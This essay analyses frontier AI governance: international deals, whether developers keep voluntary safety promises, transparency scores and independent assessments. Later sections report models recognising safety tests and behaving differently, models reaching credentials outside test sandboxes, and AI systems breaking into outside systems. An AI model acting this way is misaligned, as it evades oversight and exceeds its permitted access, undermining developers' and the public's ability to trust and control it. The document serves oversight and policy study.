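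American unpredictability may also make other countries less willing to agree to joint rules. Brookings argues that the June cut-off of foreign access to Anthropic's models increased distrust of American technology and made other governments more eager to have their own AI. A country that builds its own model for that reason may not want to give foreign testers access to it.

Chinese participation has been limited so far. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments at the start, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, but none of the three had published a framework when METR compiled an early version of its list. Two Western signatories, Mistral and Inflection AI, hadn't either. Many Chinese developers let people download their models, so foreign institutes can test them without permission, but only after release.

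A missing country matters more for some duties than for others. If American and European developers warn each other about a way around their safeguards, both are safer even if no Chinese company takes part. Telling a government that a model helped attack a hospital in its country is also useful without Chinese participation. An agreement to slow down is much more fragile, because countries face the same prisoner's dilemma as companies. The objection is therefore close to decisive against an international cap on training that leaves out the United States or China, but it is a weak reason to reject shared incident reports.

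### The Manchester Compact

Britain now wants an agreement that includes both countries. It will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an honest broker for a global deal on AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports from Politico. On 30 November he gave the proposal a name, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

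1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second and third would fill gaps in the Seoul text, which has no promise to report incidents and lets a company do without outside checks. They are still only aims, though, and the proposal doesn't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or say who counts as independent. The AI Security Institute may provide some of these details, as it is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries,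 most of which couldn't test a frontier model on their own.

The G20's big advantage over the network of institutes is that China belongs to it, but it works by consensus and its declarations don't bind anyone. At the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, which Trump boycotted, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI. Deccan Herald noted that this went against the American position of rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" of AI. The G20 did produce an agreement on AI under the American presidency in September 2026, but G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) shows that it opens with productivity, industry and growth. Burnham will probably find it easier to get the US to agree to common definitions and tests than to anything like an international regulator.

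Even without full agreement, a good standard for reporting incidents from the British institute could influence what companies do in California. This would not require a new law, because SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate international standards.

Britain has decided to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, rather than lead by example, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It plans to pass a cybersecurity bill that would make providers of essential services, including health, report serious attacks within 24 hours. Under the bill, the hospital in the earlier example would probably have to meet that deadline if it were British, but the government has announced no matching deadline for the developer whose model helped the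 attackers.

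## Do companies keep their voluntary promises?

Britain has put off its AI law, and Congress hasn't passed one, so many people still depend largely on what developers have promised. If companies reliably kept their promises, legislators would have less reason to impose duties. The record is mixed, partly because a company can fall short of a promise without plainly breaking it. It may act weeks late, act without telling anyone, or reword the promise before it comes due.

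### The 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a single set of promises. It covers all 16 companies that signed the commitments to President Biden's White House. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team then settled the rest.

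The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights, and the average for that commitment was 17%. (The study also gives a figure of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports.)

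The scores measure what companies have publicly documented, so they don't show that companies broke 47% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that kept 27 of the 30 items but documented only 16 would score 53%, when the true figure was 90%. This matters most for the security of model weights, since a detailed description of the defences could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each security item was publicly satisfied by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more.

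The method can also overrate companies. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later, but companies that already behaved well may have been quicker to sign.

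### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks in September 2024. In March 2025, METR's list included twelve of the 20 signatories. Over half of the frameworks counted in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dated from 2025, which also suggests that the deadline led companies to publish sooner.

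Six of the other eight signatories had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. Progress stopped after the deadline, and in December 2025 METR still counted the same twelve companies. Mistral, one of the six, has since signed the European code and may have given the AI Office a framework in private, but it had promised in Seoul to publish one.

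The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test by checking whether each of the 16 original signatories had publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It found that ten had not. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Meta had published a framework, so it counts as a success on METR's list, but the Midas Project considered the framework incomplete and counted Meta as a failure. METR's count is useful for checking whether companies meet deadlines, while the Midas Project's is better for checking whether they did what they said, although it relies more on the assessor's judgement.

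*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applied an even stricter standard, with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%. That is good evidence that the frameworks are thin, but it reveals little about whether companies keep their promises, because none had promised to meet aviation's standards.

### The AI Safety Index

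The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings and sent them a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

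For the seven frontier developers on Sexton's list, the three kinds of assessment compare as follows:

| Company | White House items documented by end of 2024 | Seoul framework public by March 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C |
| Google | 77% | Yes | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | Draft only | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | F |
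| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F |

The same companies do well on all three assessments, which is some evidence that the scores aren't arbitrary. But all three depend mainly on what companies publish, so a secretive company with excellent practices would score badly on each. The Future of Life Institute says it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety and has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

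The index is also only partly about promises. It grades companies on benchmark results, military work and whether they endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now, though none had promised to endorse it. An F for DeepSeek means the reviewers thought poorly of its safety practices, and DeepSeek could get that grade without breaking a promise.

The index's most relevant finding, which doesn't depend on its grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios concluded from this that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

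### Late and missing system cards

In 2023, companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, including safety test results. After three releases in 2025, critics accused companies of neglecting such promises.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But by then it had already offered the model free to anyone with an account. Calling a release experimental does not make the model less able to help people do something dangerous. Google appears to have kept this promise late, and the delay covered the weeks when outsiders had the least experience with the model.

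OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson said the model wouldn't get one because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI has a better defence than Google, because the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the current frontier, and OpenAI already had reasoning models more capable than GPT-4.1. But OpenAI itself decided that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, and outsiders couldn't check that decision against the company's unpublished test results.

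xAI has the weakest case. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes, its own framework committed it to share evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but this didn't explain why the results were missing. xAI published a card in late August, some six weeks after the release. In the same month it replaced its draft framework with a final version that no longer contained the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on cyber tests were above the thresholds that xAI had removed.

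Since January 2026, California law has required a report with each new frontier model, so publishing one is no longer purely voluntary. The voluntary practices in doubt in 2026 have mostly concerned testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished checking a model for dangers only after employees had been using it widely. This didn't break the 2023 promise, which was to test models before public release. Anthropic also interrupted a voluntary practice when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, as described in the previous section, though the White House had asked it to do so.

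### When companies rewrite their promises

Companies write their own safety frameworks and can revise them. The Seoul signatories expected this, and their commitments permit changes as long as the company explains them publicly and gives reasons (the wording is in AGORA). If it does this, a company can loosen its framework without breaking the commitments.

By that standard, two revisions in 2025 look poor. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers compared successive versions line by line:

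| Company | Earlier version | Later version in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test its safeguards | It "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted documents |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency | It "may" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | One threshold is AI research at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 pace | The threshold is research well above "historical rates" |
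| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils that review decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

The researchers found no clear justification for these changes. They add that a company might tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, and outsiders couldn't tell. Google DeepMind's new version also added harmful manipulation to the dangers it covers. But it is much easier to tell whether the company has crossed a threshold of "twice the 2020–2024 pace" than one based on "historical rates."

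**Anthropic's revision** of February 2026 matters more, because the company had done the most to popularise such frameworks and gave up the promise that critics valued most. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable at each, and that the commitment to pause applied when those safeguards weren't ready. In the new policy, Anthropic recommends measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

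Anthropic gives three reasons. First, its thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't show that the risk is low. Longer laboratory studies haven't shown that the risk is high either, and newer models are out by the time those studies finish. Second, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, and the US federal government mostly didn't. Third, no company could meet some of the highest requirements alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

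Anthropic's critics think it dropped the promise when keeping it became a disadvantage. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of regulation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

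Both accounts could be true, because rivals would have carried on if Anthropic had paused alone, making the pause both costly and less useful. Several things count in Anthropic's favour. It says it hadn't yet reached the situation it feared, so it apparently never carried on training when the old policy required it to stop. It explained the change at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. It had also kept an earlier, fairly demanding promise. In May 2025 it switched on the filters and security controls that its policy required for models that might help make biological weapons, although it wasn't certain its models had reached that threshold.

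The argument from futility is weaker than it looks, because the previous version of the policy already let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent protections. The policy therefore didn't require a pointless sacrifice in every case, and Anthropic could have tightened or clarified that exception instead of giving up the general rule. More importantly, a promise to pause only has value if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. A company that withdraws the promise shortly before that point has arguably not broken it, but the public is no better protected than if it had.

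The companies now prefer conditional promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said in 2026 that they would support the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to slow or pause first, and the proposals didn't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide. Such a promise makes sense for a company competing with others, but it is nearly impossible to break because its conditions may never be met.

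### Chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves, and two American programmes had quite different results.

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution that its members had to adopt. Members reported on their own progress, and the association didn't punish those that did badly. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' plants with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government, and allowed for differences in size and type of business. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that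 without sanctions, companies can join such a programme to benefit from its reputation while leaving other members to make the improvements. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

Their test was also better than any of the AI scorecards, because they could compare promises with emissions. They could do this only because a law required plants to report emissions in a standard form. Nobody has similar data for frontier AI, such as the number of times each company's models got around its controls last year.

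The nuclear industry did better. Nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many of them from other operators, to inspect each plant about every two years. The inspectors watch people work as well as read procedures. INPO grades each plant and tells the operators' chief executives how their plants compare, but it doesn't publish the grades. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs. In the following decades American plants had far fewer unplanned shutdowns, but government regulation also became stricter, so the improvement wasn't all due to INPO.

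*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), a history of INPO, stresses that nuclear companies knew an accident at one plant could close every plant. But peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. The board might have ignored INPO for longer if the regulator hadn't been able to keep the plant closed.

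Frontier AI meets some of the conditions that helped INPO:

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts all | Yes | Partly |
| Everyone takes part | Yes | No. Mistral and DeepSeek are outside the White House accord |
| Experts inspect actual practice | Yes, about every two years | Planned, but each company sets the controls that its auditor will check |
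| Poor results cost the company something | Yes, with peers and insurers | Not under the accord |
| A regulator can step in | Yes, it can close a plant | Yes in the EU, but the US has no dedicated federal regulator |
| Members don't compete much | Mostly true in INPO's early decades | No |

AI companies share some of the blame for each other's failures. After several of them admitted that their models had broken into outside systems, the president called in the whole industry. But a scandal at one AI company may also help its rivals, because customers who lose confidence in OpenAI can quickly move to Anthropic or Google. A nuclear operator couldn't win customers when another operator had an accident, because most electricity companies were local monopolies with regulated prices. AI companies may therefore have less reason to police each other than nuclear operators had.

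Competition is the hardest of these conditions to change, and probably nobody wants AI developers to become local monopolies. To change the others, the accord's signatories could let auditors compare companies against a common standard and show every board the results, and insurers could charge companies with bad results more. INPO's secrecy is less suitable to copy, because INPO worked alongside a regulator that had its own inspectors in the plants.

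### What would change the verdict

On the evidence so far, companies usually keep promises to publish something, though sometimes late and often in vague terms. They also keep some promises that cost real money, as Anthropic did with its filters. They are much less dependable when a promise would make them hold back a model while rivals go ahead, and four of the leading companies have now loosened their pledges to do so. Voluntary promises therefore have some value, but there is reason to doubt that they would restrain a company when restraint matters most.

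The next test is the White House accord, whose signatories agreed to hire auditors and take other first steps by 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. They will probably meet most of these deadlines, because the steps are easy and the White House is watching. Missing a deadline would therefore reveal more about whether a company takes its promises seriously than meeting one would. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a serious company has a 95% chance of hiring an auditor on time, and one that isn't serious has an 80% chance. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should become only about 54% confident that a company is serious if it meets the deadline, and 20% confident if it misses.

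Companies would provide better evidence by keeping more difficult promises. Mistral could publish the framework it promised in Seoul, or Google DeepMind could explain why it removed its numerical threshold. A company would provide stronger evidence if it postponed a launch because an auditor had found a serious fault shortly beforehand, and told the public why, even though a rival had a similar model on sale.

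## Can outsiders judge the risk from what developers disclose?

A company can publish everything it promised and still leave readers unable to tell how dangerous its models are. It may leave out the information they most need, or honestly describe a test that missed the danger. Longer documents would help with omissions, but they wouldn't reveal a danger that the test failed to detect.

### What the Transparency Index measures

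Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on 100 indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. ("Foundation model" means roughly the same as "general-purpose model.") Each indicator is a yes-or-no question worth one point, such as whether the developer discloses the wages it pays people to prepare its data.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Who gathered the answers |
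|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies, at the researchers' request |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies for themselves, the researchers for the other six |

In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies did worst on training data, training compute, how people use their models and how the models affect society. The scoring can be strict. Asked how it acquires training data, OpenAI pointed to a sentence in a system card that mentions public information from the internet, data from partners, and material from users and trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records a score of 0 for this answer. The sentence lists kinds of sources but doesn't specify which data OpenAI collected itself and which it licensed.

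The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates the decline, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder and added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which all scored below average. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only from about 55 to 49. But IBM's rise from 64 to 95 partly offset some steep falls, including Meta's from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

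Effort also affects the scores. The seven companies that submitted their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished near the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad score but see little benefit in a very good one.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a good guide to how open a company is in general, but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. IBM ranked first with Granite 3.3, a model far from the frontier. A company can earn many points without publishing anything about biological weapons, and the Index awards points for disclosure regardless of the quality of the tests behind it.

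### Checking one claim of low risk

System cards and risk reports deal with danger more directly, but readers usually cannot check the numbers. When OpenAI announced its Astra model on 3 September 2026, it listed a score of 87.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on very hard mathematics problems. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the figure to 78% three hours later and to 83% by the next day. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%. Nobody's safety depended on these scores, but a developer could revise the results of a hacking test just as easily.

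METR has checked several of Anthropic's risk documents against evidence that the public can't see. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research. Anthropic had relied on internal tests and monitoring and a staff survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that readers saw only summaries of the survey and other results.

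Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August 2026, makes a good worked example because METR later compared the public and private versions. Anthropic again argued that the risk from automated research was low. In the public version, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Doubling matters because it is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, described earlier. To check the claim, a reader would need at least:

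- Anthropic's best estimate of the speed-up, and how uncertain it was
- the measurements behind the estimate
- evidence of how much of the speed-up was due to AI
- the reasons for thinking that a speed-up of that size wasn't dangerous

The public wording, "less than two", left out a good deal about the estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

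METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. So the public claim was defensible but misleading about how close Anthropic was to its own limit.

METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.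 With that much uncertainty, nobody could reliably tell 1.97 from 2, so a range would have been more useful to readers than a claim to be on one side of 2.

Readers can't repeat the analysis in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave the public relying largely on METR's and Anthropic's word on this question.

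### Tests that miss an ability

Even a reader with every document can't learn about an ability that the tests failed to bring out. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and expected that more effort would produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

An evaluation can miss a dangerous capability if it makes too few attempts. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt. An evaluator who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), while a criminal who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one. Even if the evaluator published all ten transcripts, readers might still conclude that the model can't carry out the attack.

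Attackers can also retrain a model whose weights they have downloaded. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as harmful as possible to find out how dangerous they could become. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment and skills for such experiments, so the company asked outside experts to review its methods and results instead. They found gaps, and OpenAI changed the experiment. Such a review can catch a badly designed test, but the reviewers still depend on the developer to run the improved version.

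### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, which developers call evaluation awareness. This matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it would sabotage research or hide what it was doing.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 could tell tests from real use when asked.

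By the end of 2026, models recognised tests much more often. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In Anthropic's own tests, the model used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The improvement may be genuine, but the test can't show how much of it would remain if the model were sure it wasn't being observed.

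Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage research if it thought it could get away with it. If a test catches four out of five such models and never flags a harmless one, a pass reduces that chance to about 2%. If dangerous models usually recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only one in ten, a pass reduces the chance only to about 9%.

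Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, says in its *Scheming research* notes that it became less confident in its results as models recognised more of its tests as tests and scored almost perfectly on them. It had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, study records of what the model did in real work, or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. A model that suspects a test may not write that down in its reasoning, so looking inside is more informative than reading that reasoning. But Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that assessors need deeper access to do this, which a developer can't provide by publishing a longer system card.

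### Models that only the company uses

Developers usually publish a system card at release, when their staff may already have been using the model for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model, and testers can't learn about those procedures by questioning the model.

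Companies have begun to publish more about how they use AI internally. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. In March, the figure was 23%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

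This is much more informative than a general statement that AI helps with research, and no law required OpenAI to publish it. But the public learned the March figure eight months late, and the figures measure only how useful the agents are. To judge the danger, outsiders would need to know which systems the agents could change, how much of their work anyone checked, and how often they got around the controls.

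The October proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would make this kind of disclosure compulsory. DiMolfetta describes it as a way to give Washington a closer look. Confidential reports to the government seem the right place to start, but the government would need people who could tell whether the reports were accurate and could ask for the records behind them.

METR has shown that an outside group can check internal AI use at several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR published the findings in May, about two months after the assessment period ended. That is slow when a model can become outdated in six months, but much better than learning about a problem from a break-in.

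### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". This is meant to let an assessor working in the office ask for records the company hadn't thought to provide and talk to the engineers who know where the problems are. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants people with deep access to examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

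Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of the arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
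| Access | Company laptops, an office, and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring results | A handful of models, including their written-out reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
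| Further limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |

Anthropic's terms are clearly better for the public, at least on paper. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For METR's heavily redacted November assessment, which began in August, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. When METR publishes its next assessment, outsiders will be able to see whether the narrower redaction categories make a difference.

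At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results, and can choose what to look for. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but considers all four organisations good choices.

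Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of its promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

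The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most worrying of these limits, because outsiders know least about these models. Transluce will examine at least one. If it finds that the model deceives its users, it can tell the safety committee of OpenAI's board, which gets an unredacted report, but it can't tell the public.

OpenAI has nonetheless relaxed some of its limits on what assessors can publish. The contract terms it published in 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything about its models. Assessors now keep control of their reports, subject to redactions, and can tell readers how the redactions affected their conclusions.

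OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense when assessors find a way around a safeguard, but less sense when they find that the company's monitoring misses most misbehaviour. A fixed limit, such as the European code's 30 business days, would prevent OpenAI from using a delay to block publication altogether.

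OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. Some decline. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs. METR, which is funded by donations, took no payment from Anthropic for its long assessment but used the models for free.

### What independence requires

Financial auditors have long worked inside companies that prefer good news, and they have sometimes failed badly. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for it. Enron, which had hidden large debts, collapsed the next year, and Andersen collapsed soon after. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The act also made a committee of independent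 directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, limited how long the same partner can lead an audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

By those standards, declining payment isn't enough. METR discloses that its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably fail an accountant's independence test, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. The point about power seems more serious, because friendships might soften some judgements, but a company can end an assessment altogether by withdrawing access.

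METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticize the developers it reviews. It told the public that Anthropic's February argument was inadequate, that the company might have crossed its own threshold, and that the company had redacted most of the best evidence. METR also warned in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its practices at the time wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the review. So far, the reviews are good evidence about honest developers, but a dishonest one could withhold the most damaging records, and an assessor without full access might not notice.

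A redacted audit can still be useful. Investors rely on a financial auditor's short opinion without seeing the working papers. They can do this because the auditor applies a common standard, inspectors review the auditor's work, and a negligent auditor may have to pay damages. Frontier AI assessors work under few of these safeguards, so readers need to see more of their evidence than investors need to see from a financial auditor.

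Some of the new arrangements borrow from finance. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the board's safety committee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them, which would at least show what an assessor had checked. But the developer still chooses its assessors and decides how long they stay. The auditors that the White House accord requires will have the same weakness. A law could fix this by letting a regulator approve the assessors and requiring a developer to explain publicly why it had dismissed one.

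### Too few assessors

A practical objection is that there aren't enough qualified people. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, and covered only one kind of risk. Assessing five developers this way four times a year would take about 550 person-weeks, or twelve people working full-time. Covering biology, cybersecurity and loss of control as thoroughly would take nearly 50 people.

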